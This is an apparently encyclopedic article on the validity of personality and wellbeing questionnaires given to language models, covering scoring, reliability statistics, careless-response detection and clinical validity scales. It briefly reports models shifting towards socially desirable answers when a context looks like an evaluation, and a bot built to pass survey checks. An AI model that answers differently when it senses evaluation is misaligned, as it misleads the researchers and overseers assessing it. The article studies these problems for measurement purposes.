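# The validity of self-report questionnaires given to language models

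## How self-report questionnaires work and how they are given to language models

A self-report questionnaire is a list of short statements about the respondent, who rates each one on a fixed scale. Psychologists use them to measure personality, attitudes, wellbeing and symptoms. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have often interpreted the scores as facts about the model, such as that it is agreeable or averse to risk. Several questionnaires given together are called a self-report battery.

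The IPIP-NEO-300, a free personality inventory, consists of 300 statements such as "I worry about things", which the respondent rates from 1 (does not fit at all) to 5 (fits very well). A person who picks 4 has presumably thought back over times when she worried, and perhaps compared herself with people she knows. She may misremember or shade her answer to look calmer, but she has a history of worrying that the number can describe accurately or inaccurately. A model that answers 4 has assigned probabilities to the possible next pieces of text (tokens) and output a likely one. Its answer could come from a stable tendency of the model, but it could equally come from the way people write about worry in the training text, the developer's choices about how the assistant should describe itself, or a leaning towards the digit 4 whatever the statement. A single answer is not enough to distinguish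 these sources.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) used grammar and word-prediction tasks to test whether open-source models can access facts about themselves that outsiders cannot see. If a model has such access, its answers to a direct question should match its own internal probabilities better than they match those of a similar model. The paper found no evidence of this. The result applies to questionnaires only by analogy, because the tasks were linguistic and newer models have surpassed the ones tested. Still, it means that researchers need separate evidence before they credit a model with self-knowledge.

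### From single answers to a scale score

The row of numbered options is called a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. A single item is a poor measure because a respondent may react to an odd detail in the statement, so an inventory has many items for each trait and the scorer averages the answers. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 60 items for neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and other unpleasant emotions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count 33 of these as forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things"), and 27 as reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of it ("I keep my cool").

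Before averaging, the scorer flips each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6. Someone who answers 4 to the worry item and 2 to the cool item gets 4 and 4, which averages to 4: fairly neurotic. Someone who answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, which averages to 3, the midpoint. A habit of agreeing thus cancels out when the two kinds of item balance, and it passes straight into the score when all the items point the same way. (For language models this is a serious matter: Meyer and colleagues, who tested 56 of them, put most of the differences between models down to directional habits.)

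Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale vary together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄]

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items after the flipping. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 give 0.87, so a long scale can look more coherent than a short one whose items hang together better. By convention 0.7 or more passes.

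The correlations in this formula are calculated across respondents, so alpha is undefined if they all give the same answers. Alpha also measures only how closely answers to the items vary together, which can result from a shared trait or a shared habit of agreeing.

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying quantities are needed to reproduce the correlations among all the items, and which items go with each quantity. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the basic model as X = λW + ε, where X is the set of answers, W is the unseen traits, ε is everything else that affects the answers, and λ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each item is linked to each trait. In human data on the BFI-2, a 60-item inventory of five traits, items load strongly on their own trait and weakly on the other four,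 and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes that pattern in advance and measures how well the data fit it. One common index of fit, the CFI, should reach about 0.95.

Sühr and colleagues calculated alpha and CFI for the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under 100 different personas. When Llama 2 answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its average alpha was 0.94, higher than the 0.87 of a human sample, but its CFI for a single factor per trait was 0.49. People (0.79) and GPT-4 (0.78) also fell below the CFI threshold on this simple factor model. When the researchers allowed three sub-factors per trait, the CFI rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. All three language models are long out of date, and newer ones may fit better. But for any language model, alpha can be read as reliability only if the factor model holds,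 and alpha can be high even when it doesn't.

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. The evidence for it is mostly indirect: the expected factor structure, correlations with tests of related traits, and the absence of correlations with unrelated ones. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with an independent measure, usually behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) test for criterion validity, which they call ecological validity. For instance, they compare a model's score on a sexism questionnaire with the words it uses in reference letters for men and for women. A scale can have good construct validity but poor criterion validity, and Contreras (2026)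 reports such a case in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Psychologists have gathered such evidence for the well-known inventories, but they gathered it from people. Applying it to another population requires measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues illustrate with two equally extraverted people, one in Boston and one in San Francisco. Their answers should follow the same distribution regardless of city. This condition is hard even to state when comparing a person with a language model, because it presupposes that the model has some level of extraversion in the human sense.

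### Putting the items to a model

The researcher writes a prompt that contains an instruction, the statement, the numbered options and usually a request to answer with only a number. The researcher then makes several other choices, which differ between published studies.

Researchers can give a model each item in a new conversation, called a fresh context, or give it the whole questionnaire in one conversation. In a fresh context, the model sees none of its earlier answers. In a single conversation, it sees the previous items and its replies to them, which is closer to what a person experiences. But the model can then make later answers match earlier ones, so some of the consistency in its answers may result from the format. Most of the recent studies use fresh contexts, but these don't work for questionnaires whose later questions depend on earlier answers. Meyer and colleagues got around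 this by giving each model the recorded answers of 1,507 people, one person's history at a time, and recording the model's probabilities for the next answer.

The researcher must also decide how to read the reply. The simplest way is to let the model write text and extract the number with a parsing rule. Constrained generation uses software to block every output except the valid options. Researchers can also skip the written answer, take the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "1" to "5", and rescale them to add up to one, which lets them compute an expected score. Jung and colleagues chose written text because earlier work on multiple-choice tasks had found it more reliable than first-token probabilities. In Contreras's study the choice hardly mattered, since the expected score and the average of 30 written answers correlated at 0.999 in the seven models that exposed their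 probabilities. His prompt required a minimal, fixed reply format, which probably left the models little room to begin with anything but a number. First-token probabilities are less reliable when a model tends to begin with an explanation.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same or nearly the same answers. Meyer and colleagues used zero to remove sampling noise, but at that setting a model with 51% of its probability on 4 and 49% on 2 looks identical to a model with 100% on 4. Contreras ran every item 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, which draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and Jung and colleagues made five runs at each model's default setting. A high temperature does not guarantee varied answers. Sühr and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on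 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, and most items got the same answer every time. In the 25 newer models that Contreras tested, the answers to every item varied at least a little.

Models do not answer every item. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven instruments to nine models in Chinese and English, five times each. They repeated any failed item up to five times, kept the first valid answer and otherwise recorded the item as missing. Even so, 13.32% of the answers were missing, with the largest share for DeepSeek-V3.2 (37.81%) and the smallest for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (1.94%). The share also varied with content, from 35.56% on one extraversion scale and 27.44% on emotional stability to less than 3.4% on scales for dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. Every model had more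 missing answers in English than in Chinese. A classifier given only the pattern of missing answers identified the model about 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

So the average over the items a model answered covers different items for different models. The true rate of reluctance is also higher than 13%, because a model that refused four times and complied on the fifth counts as having answered. But Shao and colleagues capped replies at 32 tokens, so some missing answers may be explanations that exceeded the limit. Contreras's models each refused fewer than 0.1% of the items. He wrote most of the items himself, about observable habits of chatbots, which must have helped. But he also gave the models a 44-item human inventory, so the instructions and the choice of models probably matter as well.

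How researchers treat missing answers can change the result. Sühr and colleagues scored non-answers as 3, which turns a refusal into a neutral opinion. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which compares models with respondents to a large European survey, leaves non-answers missing and does not ask again. The models in that study had very few missing answers. On a question about personal responsibility for the climate, 332 people said they did not know, refused or gave no answer, while the parser failed on one answer from Gemini and none from GPT-5-mini. These counts measure slightly different things, but a "don't know" is information about a person's opinion, and the simulated respondents provided almost none of that information.

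### Runs, models and personas as respondents

A respondent in a human survey is a person, but with language models a respondent could be a single run, a model, or a model under an assigned persona (a short description of a character for the model to play). Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. Alpha and factor analysis both use a table with one row per respondent, so what they measure depends on what counts as a respondent.

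Suppose a researcher runs one model a hundred times, with each item in a fresh context, and treats the runs as a hundred respondents. The answers within a run are independent random draws, because the model produces each one without seeing the others. The expected correlation between items is therefore zero, and by the formula above so is alpha, no matter how stable and distinctive the model's average answers are. If the model answers the whole form in one conversation, correlations can appear, but they result from the model's own earlier answers.

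When researchers pool runs from several models, the items correlate because the models differ, and extra runs of each model mostly repeat those differences. In one half of his data, Contreras had 15 runs of each of 25 models, or 375 rows. The standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.05 for 375 independent people, but it is about 0.2 for 25 models. Contreras therefore weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once.

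A sample of 25 models provides fewer than 25 independent observations, because models from one developer often share training data, methods and guidelines on tone. Shao and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly indistinguishable across 20 traits, but two Gemini 2.5 models differed clearly, so no single correction for model family would fit every case. Contreras addressed the problem by repeating the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models and so depended heavily on them.

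Giving a model different personas produces varied answers, so the resulting table looks like data from a human sample. The variety comes from whoever wrote the persona descriptions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which uses models in place of survey respondents, presents the same sort of persona in three formats: an interview transcript, a description addressed to "you", and a description in the first person. One of its instructions tells the model to convince readers that the answer came from the persona's point of view, which no survey asks of a person.

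A language model's answers can also vary less on repetition than the statistical model used to analyze them implies. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses a Korean prompt that instructs the language model to be the person described, avoid guessing from stereotypes, and output a single digit from 1 to 4. It analyzes the answers with a Rasch model, which predicts each answer from the respondent's level on the trait and the difficulty of the item. The Rasch model also implies how much a respondent's estimated level should vary between occasions. In two comparisons, over 157 and 185 personas, the variance between occasions was only 0.38 and 0.34 of what the Rasch model implied, so error margins calculated from it are too wide for these respondents.

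When a questionnaire is given to a language model, any statistic that needs a sample of people needs a stated substitute for that sample. Jung and colleagues could not find one they were willing to defend, so they treated each model as an individual and left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis. This is a real loss, since both are standard tools, but it is easier to defend than reporting an alpha without saying what each row of data represents. In one experiment, Sühr and colleagues instead created variation by fixing the answer to the first item at one of the five options and letting the model complete the other 59. It is hard to say what population the resulting hundred forms represent.

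### Why the practice spread, and Pikuliak's objection

Questionnaires are easy to use. They are short and standardised, and they come with a psychological theory and decades of human data, whereas a good behavioural test of a model takes much more work. Developers now deliberately shape the character of their assistants and want to check the result. Safety researchers want early signs that a model is inclined towards risky or harmful behaviour. Others have given models wellbeing scales, which would be an obvious source of evidence about the welfare of AI systems if the answers meant what they mean in people. Social scientists hope to replace some human participants with simulated ones.

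Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, made an early general objection to giving language models self-report questionnaires. He wrote that researchers had turned to polls and questionnaires designed for humans because people had become better at building language models than at analysing them, and existing benchmarks were narrow, generalised badly and leaked into training data. He thought this approach could easily give false results, which were dangerous at a time when people were arguing about AI safety and regulation. He supported this by reviewing several papers and pointing out their weaknesses.

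An argument of that kind can show that particular studies went wrong, but not that every questionnaire must mislead. Pikuliak's warning was about how easily the method fails. A defender might also reply that human surveys often produce false results. People answer without reading, flatter themselves, agree with everything, or give two questionnaires similar scores only because they filled in both on the same afternoon. Survey researchers have spent decades developing ways to catch these problems, but their methods assume many independent people whose attention can lapse and who have reputations to protect. A language model learns how to talk about itself in post-training, when a developer turns a model first trained to predict text into an assistant. It is therefore an open question which survey checks are still meaningful for a language model.

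## Careless answering and the statistics that detect it

Careless responding is answering without regard to what the item says. Survey researchers differ on whether the definition should include the cause. Huang and colleagues defined it in 2012 by low motivation to follow the instructions, interpret the items and answer accurately. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, prefer a later definition by Ward and Meade, in which respondents are careless if they do not base their answers on the content of the item, whether because they did not read it, did not understand it or did not want to think about it. This definition suits language models better, because a model's answers can fail to depend on the item, while it is unclear what low motivation would be in a model.

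*Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) describes two forms of careless answering. Some careless people answer too inconsistently, which researchers loosely call random answering. Others answer too consistently, by ticking 4 for every item or repeating 1-2-3-4-5 until the form ends.

Unlike a careless respondent, a liar has to read the item to know which answer serves her. So does someone giving socially desirable answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, describe models that drift towards socially preferred answers when the context looks like an evaluation, and a model can do that only if the item's content affects its answer.

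Misunderstanding is harder to classify, because only some cases count as careless answering. *Answering the persona, not the person* summarises a standard theory in which answering a survey question has four stages: the respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and translates it into one of the options. Someone who thinks "I keep my cool" is about room temperature goes wrong at the first stage but completes the other three, so her answer still depends on the item's wording. Someone who cannot understand the sentence and ticks 3 to move on is careless by Ward and Meade's definition.

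### Why people answer carelessly, and why it matters

The usual explanation for careless answering is that people get tired or bored, or want to finish. Personality inventories can have 240 or 338 items, and Welz and Alfons cite evidence that many careless respondents start attentively but stop paying attention partway through. Denison and Wiernik add that people who take part for course credit or a small payment may just want to finish quickly.

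A few careless respondents can spoil a dataset. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, notes that careless answers can lower reliability, shift averages, distort the factor structure, and weaken or strengthen correlations. The least obvious of these effects is that they can strengthen correlations. Suppose attentive people average 1.5 on each of two unrelated scales, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one respondent in ten answers carelessly and averages 3 on both, with the same spread. The two scales now correlate at 0.45 because the careless respondents tend to score higher on both.

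Fatigue cannot explain a language model's answers when the researcher presents each item in a fresh context, because every item is then the first. In a single long conversation, the answers may well change with an item's position, but the cause would be the earlier text, including the model's own answers, so a break would not help.

### Trap items and response times

An instructed-response item tells the respondent what to choose, as in "select 'disagree' for this statement". A bogus item has only one sensible answer. For example, attentive people strongly disagree that they are "paid biweekly by leprechauns". Researchers remove anyone who fails more than a set number of these check items. This works if people who ignore the ordinary items also ignore the check items. Denison and Wiernik point out that some people avoid detection by skimming the form for check items.

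For language models, passing a trap item says very little about the other items. Developers train models to follow explicit instructions, so the trap tests something that post-training has already rewarded. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), models answer typical attention checks arguably better than people do. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials. "I worry about things" has no correct answer in this sense, and a model's skill at finding correct answers does not carry over to it. (A failure is still worth knowing about, since a model that outputs 4 when told to output 2 probably has a problem with the format or a very strong preference for 4.)

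Bogus items are also difficult to use with language models because they depend on a clear difference between absurd statements and ordinary ones, and many statements that are ordinary for a person are absurd for a model. For example, no employer pays a model biweekly, and "I sleep badly" has no obvious true answer for a model.

Response time is the simplest check. The researcher records how long each person took and removes anyone whose time is below a cut-off, such as a third of the median. This is sound for people, who need some minimum time to read a sentence and think about it. With a language model, the delay depends on the hardware, the server load and the length of the text, and the computation for each token is roughly fixed, whatever the item says.

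For models that write out reasoning before they answer, the number of reasoning tokens is an unreliable sign of careful answering, because the tester usually decides how much reasoning there will be. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* set the reasoning effort of its model, gpt-oss-120b, to low and capped the output at 512 tokens, so a short trace would reflect those settings. Even a long trace shows only that the model produced more text about the item, and that text could still be about what an assistant ought to say.

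### Runs and variability

The longest run, or longstring, is the greatest number of identical answers in a row. Researchers flag a respondent whose longest run exceeds a cut-off, which they have to choose themselves. Denison and Wiernik suggest asking which patterns an attentive person could not produce. An attentive person could give the same answer to every item on a scale of positive feelings, though this is unlikely. Doing so on the BFI-10, a ten-item test of five traits, makes no sense because agreeing with some items contradicts agreeing with others.

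When a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, checking for the longest run of identical answers can flag honest people. The Korean survey used in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* asked adults whether they could do seven things on a computer without help. About 14% chose "not at all" for all seven. Among people over 60 with at most a primary education, the figure was 86%, and most of them presumably cannot use a computer and answered accurately. None of the 1,300 simulated respondents chose "not at all" for all seven. Another 11% of the people chose the highest option throughout, as did 11% of the simulated respondents. Excluding everyone who gave seven identical answers would therefore have removed at least a quarter of the people and a much smaller share of the simulated respondents.

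The longest run of identical answers also depends on the order of the items. People answer items one after another, but when a model answers each item in a fresh context, the only order is that of the rows in the researcher's spreadsheet, and sorting them differently can change the longest run without changing any answer. The share of items given the most common answer does not depend on order. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applies a measure of this kind, adapted from clinical tests, to models' decisions about whether to keep or withdraw an answer.

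The same limit applies to methods for finding subtler patterns. *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research* points out that the existing indices miss alternating answers and diagonal lines (1-2-3-4-5), and proposes predicting each answer from the previous one. This method can't be used when a model answers each item in a fresh context, because there is no previous answer to predict from.

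Within-person variability is the standard deviation of one respondent's answers. Yentes and Wilhelm (2023), in the software package manual *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding*, report that some researchers flag low values, which indicate that the respondent repeated the same answer, while others flag high values, which indicate that the respondent jumped randomly between answers. The measure therefore needs two cut-offs, and both depend on how much attentive respondents' answers vary.

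Language models spread their answers less than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them complete 68 workplace items. The average standard deviation within a respondent was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the people. A minimum standard deviation based on human data would therefore flag too many models. A narrow spread can mean that a model ignored the items, but it can also result from cautious answers near the middle or from a profile with too little information to justify a strong answer. Averaging 30 runs per item before computing the standard deviation also removes some of the variation.

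### Agreement between items

Even-odd consistency is calculated for one respondent on a questionnaire with several scales. The researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, splits each scale into its odd and even items, and averages each half. The index is the correlation between the two averages across scales. Someone who reads the items should have similar averages on both halves of a scale, with high averages on some scales and low averages on others. The index needs a respondent whose traits differ in level, because otherwise there are no trait differences across scales to produce a correlation.

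This check works better on models than on people in one respect. People can remember their earlier answers, but a model answering in fresh contexts cannot, so agreement between the two halves must come from something that persists across contexts, such as a trait, a learned self-description or a response habit.

Psychometric synonyms are pairs of items that correlate strongly and positively across the whole sample, and psychometric antonyms are pairs that correlate strongly and negatively. The default cutoffs in Yentes and Wilhelm's software are 0.60 and −0.60. For each respondent, the researcher correlates answers to the first item in each pair with answers to the second, separately for synonyms and antonyms. An attentive respondent's correlation should be high for synonyms and strongly negative for antonyms.

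This procedure assumes that most of the sample is attentive, because the sample defines which items count as synonyms. It is not clear which sample to use for language models. Pairs from human data are only appropriate if the items correlate in the same way in models, and *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) found that they did not in the three models it compared with people, though those models are now old. Pairs from a sample of models may be worse. If models differ mostly in how strongly they favour one end of the scale, as Meyer and colleagues found, then a model that agrees more with "I worry about things" will also agree more with "I keep my cool", and the software would list the two items as synonyms.

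Asking the same question twice avoids the problem, since both copies should get the same answer in any population. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three items twice, with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the 139 usable pairs and correlated at 0.55. For 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same scale, the models' average answers correlated at 0.915 across the two occasions. Averages over many items were thus quite stable, even though single answers were fairly unstable.

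Changing three answers in ten within a few minutes would suggest inattention in a person, but not necessarily in a model. If a model puts 82% of its probability on one option and 18% on another, two independent draws match only 70.5% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), even though the item produces exactly the same probabilities both times. Researchers who use repeated items on models should therefore compare the match rate with the rate implied by the model's own probabilities.

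Several published studies calculate one or two related statistics, mostly on simulated survey respondents, but none appears to have applied the full set of careless-responding indices to language models' self-reports.

### When the item is at fault

Consistency rules can also go wrong with people. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several questionnaires to 515 adults who read Chinese, as a human comparison for their training experiment on models (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*). They had planned to exclude anyone who answered inconsistently on two or more of five pairs of self-esteem items, each with one positively worded item and one negatively worded item.

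The rule would have removed 139 people, or 27% of the sample. Without one pair, it would have removed 95 fewer, leaving 44 people, or under 9%. Nobody had failed more than one of the four attention checks, admitted to answering carelessly, or finished in under a third of the median time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the wording of that pair was probably at fault, and kept everyone. They reran the analysis with the planned rule and four variants of it, and reached the same conclusions.

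This seems right, and it applies more generally. If a respondent's inconsistent answers are spread over many pairs, the respondent is probably the cause, but if many respondents are inconsistent on the same pair, the problem is probably the pair. Kim's statistical model makes the same ambiguity explicit. It treats the observed answers as a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution for engaged respondents and Q is everything else, so Q captures both careless answers and any error in P.

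The item deserves even more suspicion when a language model is answering, since most inventories were written for people with bodies and life histories. "I sleep well" and "I sleep badly" are opposites for a person but may both be false for a model, so a model can have good reason to reject both, even though doing so fails the antonym check.

### Distance from the typical pattern

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of answers is, taking into account which answers normally go together. For a respondent with answers x, in a sample with averages μ and covariance matrix S, it is

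D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two opposite items each have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.6. A respondent who answers 4 and 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 1.25. One who answers 4 and 4 has a D² of 5, although each answer is just as close to its average. Researchers flag large values on the assumption that most of the sample is attentive and that careless answers are unusual, but this can also flag an honest person with an unusual character.

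When the mean and covariance matrix S are estimated from a human sample, a model's Mahalanobis distance mostly measures how different it is from people. A sample of models often can't be used instead, because S has no inverse when there are fewer respondents than items. For example, 25 models are too few for a 60-item inventory. Adding repeated runs of each model can make S invertible, but the extra variation is mostly sampling noise.

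Person-fit statistics start from a model of how answers depend on the trait. The best known, l_z, takes the log-probability of a respondent's answers given her estimated trait level, subtracts the value expected at that level, and divides by the standard deviation. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, explain that large negative values indicate careless answers, because the answers are less probable than expected. Researchers often compare l_z with a standard normal distribution, but *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) notes that this is wrong when the trait level is estimated, as it nearly always is. A simpler alternative is the correlation between a respondent's answers and the average answer to each item. A value near zero suggests that she answered at random.

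Both measures catch answers that are too erratic, but language models tend to give answers that are too predictable. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* reports infit, which compares the scatter of answers around the Rasch model's predictions with the expected amount and should be about 1. For the simulated respondents, infit was below 0.70 on 12 of 14 items, and Cronbach's alpha was about 0.94. These infit values are for items, not respondents, but answers that are too predictable on nearly every item will not usually produce a large negative l_z. A researcher who looked only for erratic answers would therefore probably find no problem with this dataset.

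The newest methods look for the point at which carelessness begins. Welz and Alfons's method, CODERS, gives every answer two numbers. The first is the reconstruction error from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the answers and then reconstructs them. The network learns the patterns typical of attentive people, so it reconstructs careless answers badly. The second is the length of any repeating pattern that the answer belongs to. A statistical test then looks for an item after which the average of either number changes.

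In simulations based on a 300-item inventory, CODERS rarely flagged attentive people and missed 18 to 26% of those who became careless. When it detected a change, its estimate of where the change occurred was typically off by two or three items. But it missed more than half of the people who switched to purely random answers, and about three-quarters of those who switched early, even at its most lenient setting. Older methods did no better in that simulation.

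Changepoint analysis assumes that a respondent starts out attentive and later becomes careless. A model that sees each item in a fresh context cannot change partway through, so a changepoint would only show that the later items differ from the earlier ones. The method could be useful when all the items are given in a single long conversation, for example to find the item at which a model starts repeating its previous digit.

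### Two respondents to a ten-item questionnaire

The example below shows the difference between detecting careless answers and establishing that answers are accurate. The questionnaire has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item for each of five traits. Respondent A answers 4 to everything. Respondent B is a language model that has learned a stock description of an assistant as considerate, thorough, calm, curious, and neither shy nor outgoing. It compares each statement with the description and picks the number that fits.

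| Item | Trait and keying | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I start conversations | Extraversion, forward | 4 | 3 |
| 2. I find fault with people | Agreeableness, reverse | 4 | 1 |
| 3. I finish what I begin | Conscientiousness, forward | 4 | 5 |
| 4. I stay calm under pressure | Neuroticism, reverse | 4 | 4 |
| 5. I enjoy new ideas | Openness, forward | 4 | 5 |
| 6. I avoid talking to people | Extraversion, reverse | 4 | 3 |
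| 7. I am considerate | Agreeableness, forward | 4 | 5 |
| 8. I leave tasks half done | Conscientiousness, reverse | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I worry a lot | Neuroticism, forward | 4 | 2 |
| 10. I have little imagination | Openness, reverse | 4 | 2 |

A's longest run is 10 and the standard deviation of its answers is 0. Flipping the reverse-keyed items gives 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 for the first item of each trait and 2, 4, 2, 4, 2 for the second, so the even-odd correlation is −1. The antonym correlation is undefined because the answers do not vary. A's trait scores are all 3, which would look like a moderate personality to anyone who saw only the scores. A is an extreme case of directional response bias, and almost any of the checks would catch it.

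B's longest run is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.6. The flipped answers are 3, 5, 5, 2, 5 for the first items and 3, 5, 5, 2, 4 for the second, which correlate at 0.95. The antonym correlation is −0.95. If the researcher added an instructed item, B would probably follow it. Its Mahalanobis distance and person fit would depend on the comparison sample, but a calm, considerate and organised respondent is not unusual. B passes every check even though it did not examine how it behaves to produce any of its answers.

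### What follows from passing the checks

A researcher who treats clean answers as good evidence about a language model needs something like this argument:

1. A careless answer ignores the content of the item.
2. Answers that ignore content leave statistical traces.
3. Answers without such traces therefore used the content.
4. Answers that used the content describe the respondent.

Careless answers by definition ignore the content of the item, and this is unusually easy to test in models. Denison and Wiernik mention blank or nonsensical items as a way to study content-free answering in people. For a model, the researcher can replace the statement with a blank or an invented word, keep the answer options, and check how much the probabilities of the answers "1" to "5" change. If they barely change, the content had little effect. The result will often be a matter of degree, since a model can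 favour high numbers in general but favour them more for some statements than for others.

The claim that careless answering leaves traces is only partly true even of people, as the simulated random answers show. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis tested several detection methods on nine surveys and found that success depended less on the complexity of the method than on whether the survey contained overlapping items. If every question is about something different, a careless person has no expected pattern to break. They also note that nobody knows for certain who was inattentive, so the error rates on real data are uncertain.

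If a person's answers show no traces of carelessness, it is reasonable to infer that the person used the content of the items, mainly because most people pay attention. Suppose 10% of a sample is careless, and the checks catch half of them and wrongly flag 3% of the rest. About 5% of those who pass are still careless. That is acceptable, but the figure is low more because few people were careless in the first place than because of the checks. There is no such starting rate for language models. It is still often plausible that a capable model used the content, and blank items can confirm this more directly than any of the indices.

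The weakest step by far is the inference that answers based on the items' content describe the respondent. It can fail for people too, since someone can read the items and still give false or flattering answers. But a sincere person answers from her own past, while a language model may answer from a stock description, as B does, or only according to whether the statement sounds flattering.

A respondent that answers 4 to every flattering statement and 2 to every unflattering one would answer the same ten items 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2, 4, 2, 2, 2. The longest run is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.05, and the even-odd correlation is 1.00, higher than B's. The correlation depends entirely on neuroticism, the only trait here whose high end is unflattering. If the researcher had scored those two items as emotional stability instead, all ten answers would be 4 after flipping, and the correlation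 would be undefined. Relabeling a scale this way can therefore change the index from perfect to undefined, and in neither case do the answers reveal anything about the respondent.

Simulated respondents are a more realistic counterexample. In the Korean study, a single language model answered once under each of 1,300 assigned personas, and the answers had a very high alpha. They clearly depended on the items, but they were about invented people. One could say that each set of answers describes its respondent if the respondent is the model under a persona. But the sets cannot all be true of the model itself, and their coherence does not help identify one that is.

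The default assistant may be accurate when it gives a stock description of itself as patient and thorough, because the developer trained the model to be both. Similarly, a nurse who recites her hospital's code of conduct may also live by it. B may therefore finish what it begins, even if its answers are copied. But it would give the same ten answers if it routinely left tasks half done, so a researcher has to give it tasks to find out whether it finishes them.

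## Validity scales taken from clinical personality tests

Survey researchers worry mostly about people who don't read the items, but clinical psychologists also deal with people who read every item and have something to gain from the result. A parent in a custody dispute may want to look healthier than she is, and someone claiming compensation may want to look sicker. The large clinical inventories therefore contain validity scales, extra scores that the psychologist checks before interpreting any others. Researchers have tried this approach on language models, both by giving them a clinical inventory and by building a new screen on the same principle.

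### How a clinician screens a profile

The MMPI-2, the second edition of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, has 567 statements about symptoms, beliefs and attitudes, which the respondent marks true or false. Two of its validity scales detect when people answer without regard to content. VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) counts contradictory answers to pairs of related statements, which are common when someone answers at random. TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) uses only pairs with opposite content, so marking both "true" or both "false" is a contradiction. It detects people who mark everything true or everything false.

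Exaggeration is harder to detect because very ill people also give unusual answers. The F scale counts answers that are rare in the general population. The Fp scale counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients, so illness is a less likely explanation for them. The L and K scales detect the opposite distortion. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, which used a later edition, says that L identifies people who deny common shortcomings and K identifies people who claim to be unrealistically well adjusted.

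The Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI) has four similar validity scales: inconsistency, infrequency, negative impression and positive impression. *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives* gives "I don't take criticism very well" as one of the nine positive-impression items. Few people can honestly deny all of these faults, though anyone might honestly deny one of them.

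Raw scores on these scales mean little until the psychologist compares them with a reference group, usually by converting them to T-scores:

T = 50 + 10·(x − μ)/σ

where x is the raw score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in the reference group. A T-score of 70 is thus two standard deviations above that group's average. The authors of *Pain management program outcomes in veterans with chronic pain* left out 16 patients who scored at least 80 on VRIN or at least 100 on F.

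A cut-off of this kind is only as good as its reference group. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* compares recent Canadian students with the American adults who supplied the norms around 1990. A quarter of the students scored 70 or more on negative impression. It's unlikely that so many were exaggerating, and more likely that the norms no longer fit.

Clinicians also read the scales in a fixed order. According to the University of Minnesota Press's *MMPI-2 Training Slides* (2015), an Fp above 100 indicates deliberate exaggeration only if VRIN and TRIN are both below 70, because random or fixed answering could otherwise explain the score. A high F with an Fp below 70 more likely reflects severe illness, distress or unintentional exaggeration.

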